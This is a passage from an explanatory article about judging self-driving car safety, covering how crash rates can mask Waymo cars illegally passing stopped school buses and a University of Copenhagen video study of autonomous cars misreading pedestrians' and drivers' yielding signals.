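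A fleet can have a low crash rate without having learned to stop for school buses. Suppose it has 40 injury crashes over 50 million miles, where human drivers would have had 200, a reduction of 80%. If its cars also illegally passed 50 stopped school buses, and one such pass in 1,000 injures somebody, those passes would add only 0.05 expected crashes, and the reduction would still be about 80%. The crash rate would be practically the same whether the cars met 5,000 stopped buses and passed 1% of them or met 100 and passed half, although in the second case the fleet has hardly learned the rule.

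It is also hard to tell whether the cars handle school buses better than people do. Human drivers pass them illegally an estimated 42 million times a year, according to Education Week. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so that is about one violation per 79,000 miles. Waymo's cars received 12 citations in just over seven weeks. At two million miles a week, that is one per 1.2 million miles, so the cars seem about 15 times better. But the human figure estimates all violations, while the Waymo figure includes only those that led to a citation and that Waymo linked to this fault. On the other hand, Waymo's cars drive mostly in cities and may meet more school buses per mile than the average driver.

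School Bus Fleet reports that human drivers committed the vast majority of Austin's thousands of stop-arm violations that school year. This doesn't show whether human drivers or Waymo's cars are more likely to pass a stopped bus illegally, since human drivers vastly outnumber Waymo's cars. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of stopped buses it met, a figure NHTSA asked Waymo for.

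Waymo argues in its report that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus, which may explain why nobody was hit. But a child who steps out in front of a bus relies on the convention that stopped traffic stays stopped, and a car that starts moving again breaks it even if it would have braked for her. The August 2025 release also gave the same fault to the whole driverless fleet, whereas a human driver's misunderstanding of the rule is limited to that driver.

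### Cars that misread an offer

Crash rates and citations don't record most of the awkward encounters in which a car waits when it should go. For *The Halting Problem* (2023), Barry Brown, a University of Copenhagen professor who studies how people interact with technology, worked with Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen to analyse videos that people had posted online of rides in Waymo cars and in Teslas using FSD. They examined the movements of the car and the people around it moment by moment, treating slowing, stopping and creeping as ways road users signal who will go. They found that the cars sometimes failed to yield, or didn't go when others yielded to them.

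When the university publicised the research, it described an encounter with a family of four standing at the kerb of a residential street with no crossing. A self-driving car approached and slowed, and the parents waved it on, but it stopped beside them for 11 seconds. The family took this as an offer to cross. When they began to cross, the car started moving and they jumped back. A passenger leaned out to apologise and explained that the car was self-driving.

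The car made both kinds of mistake within a few seconds. It first failed to accept the family's offer to let it go, then moved off after its own stop had looked like an offer to let them cross. Drivers can avoid hitting people who might step into the road just by stopping, but to yield, they must also make clear that they will stay stopped until those people have crossed.

These videos can't show how often such failures happen, because people are more likely to post an odd encounter than an uneventful one, and the software has changed a great deal since. They also don't show whether a coded rule or a learned policy made the car hesitate. A crash database would not include the family's encounter, and a log of the car's speed would show only a cautious stop. To tell that the car had misjudged whose turn it was, an analyst would need a record of the wave, the 11-second wait and the family's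 first step.
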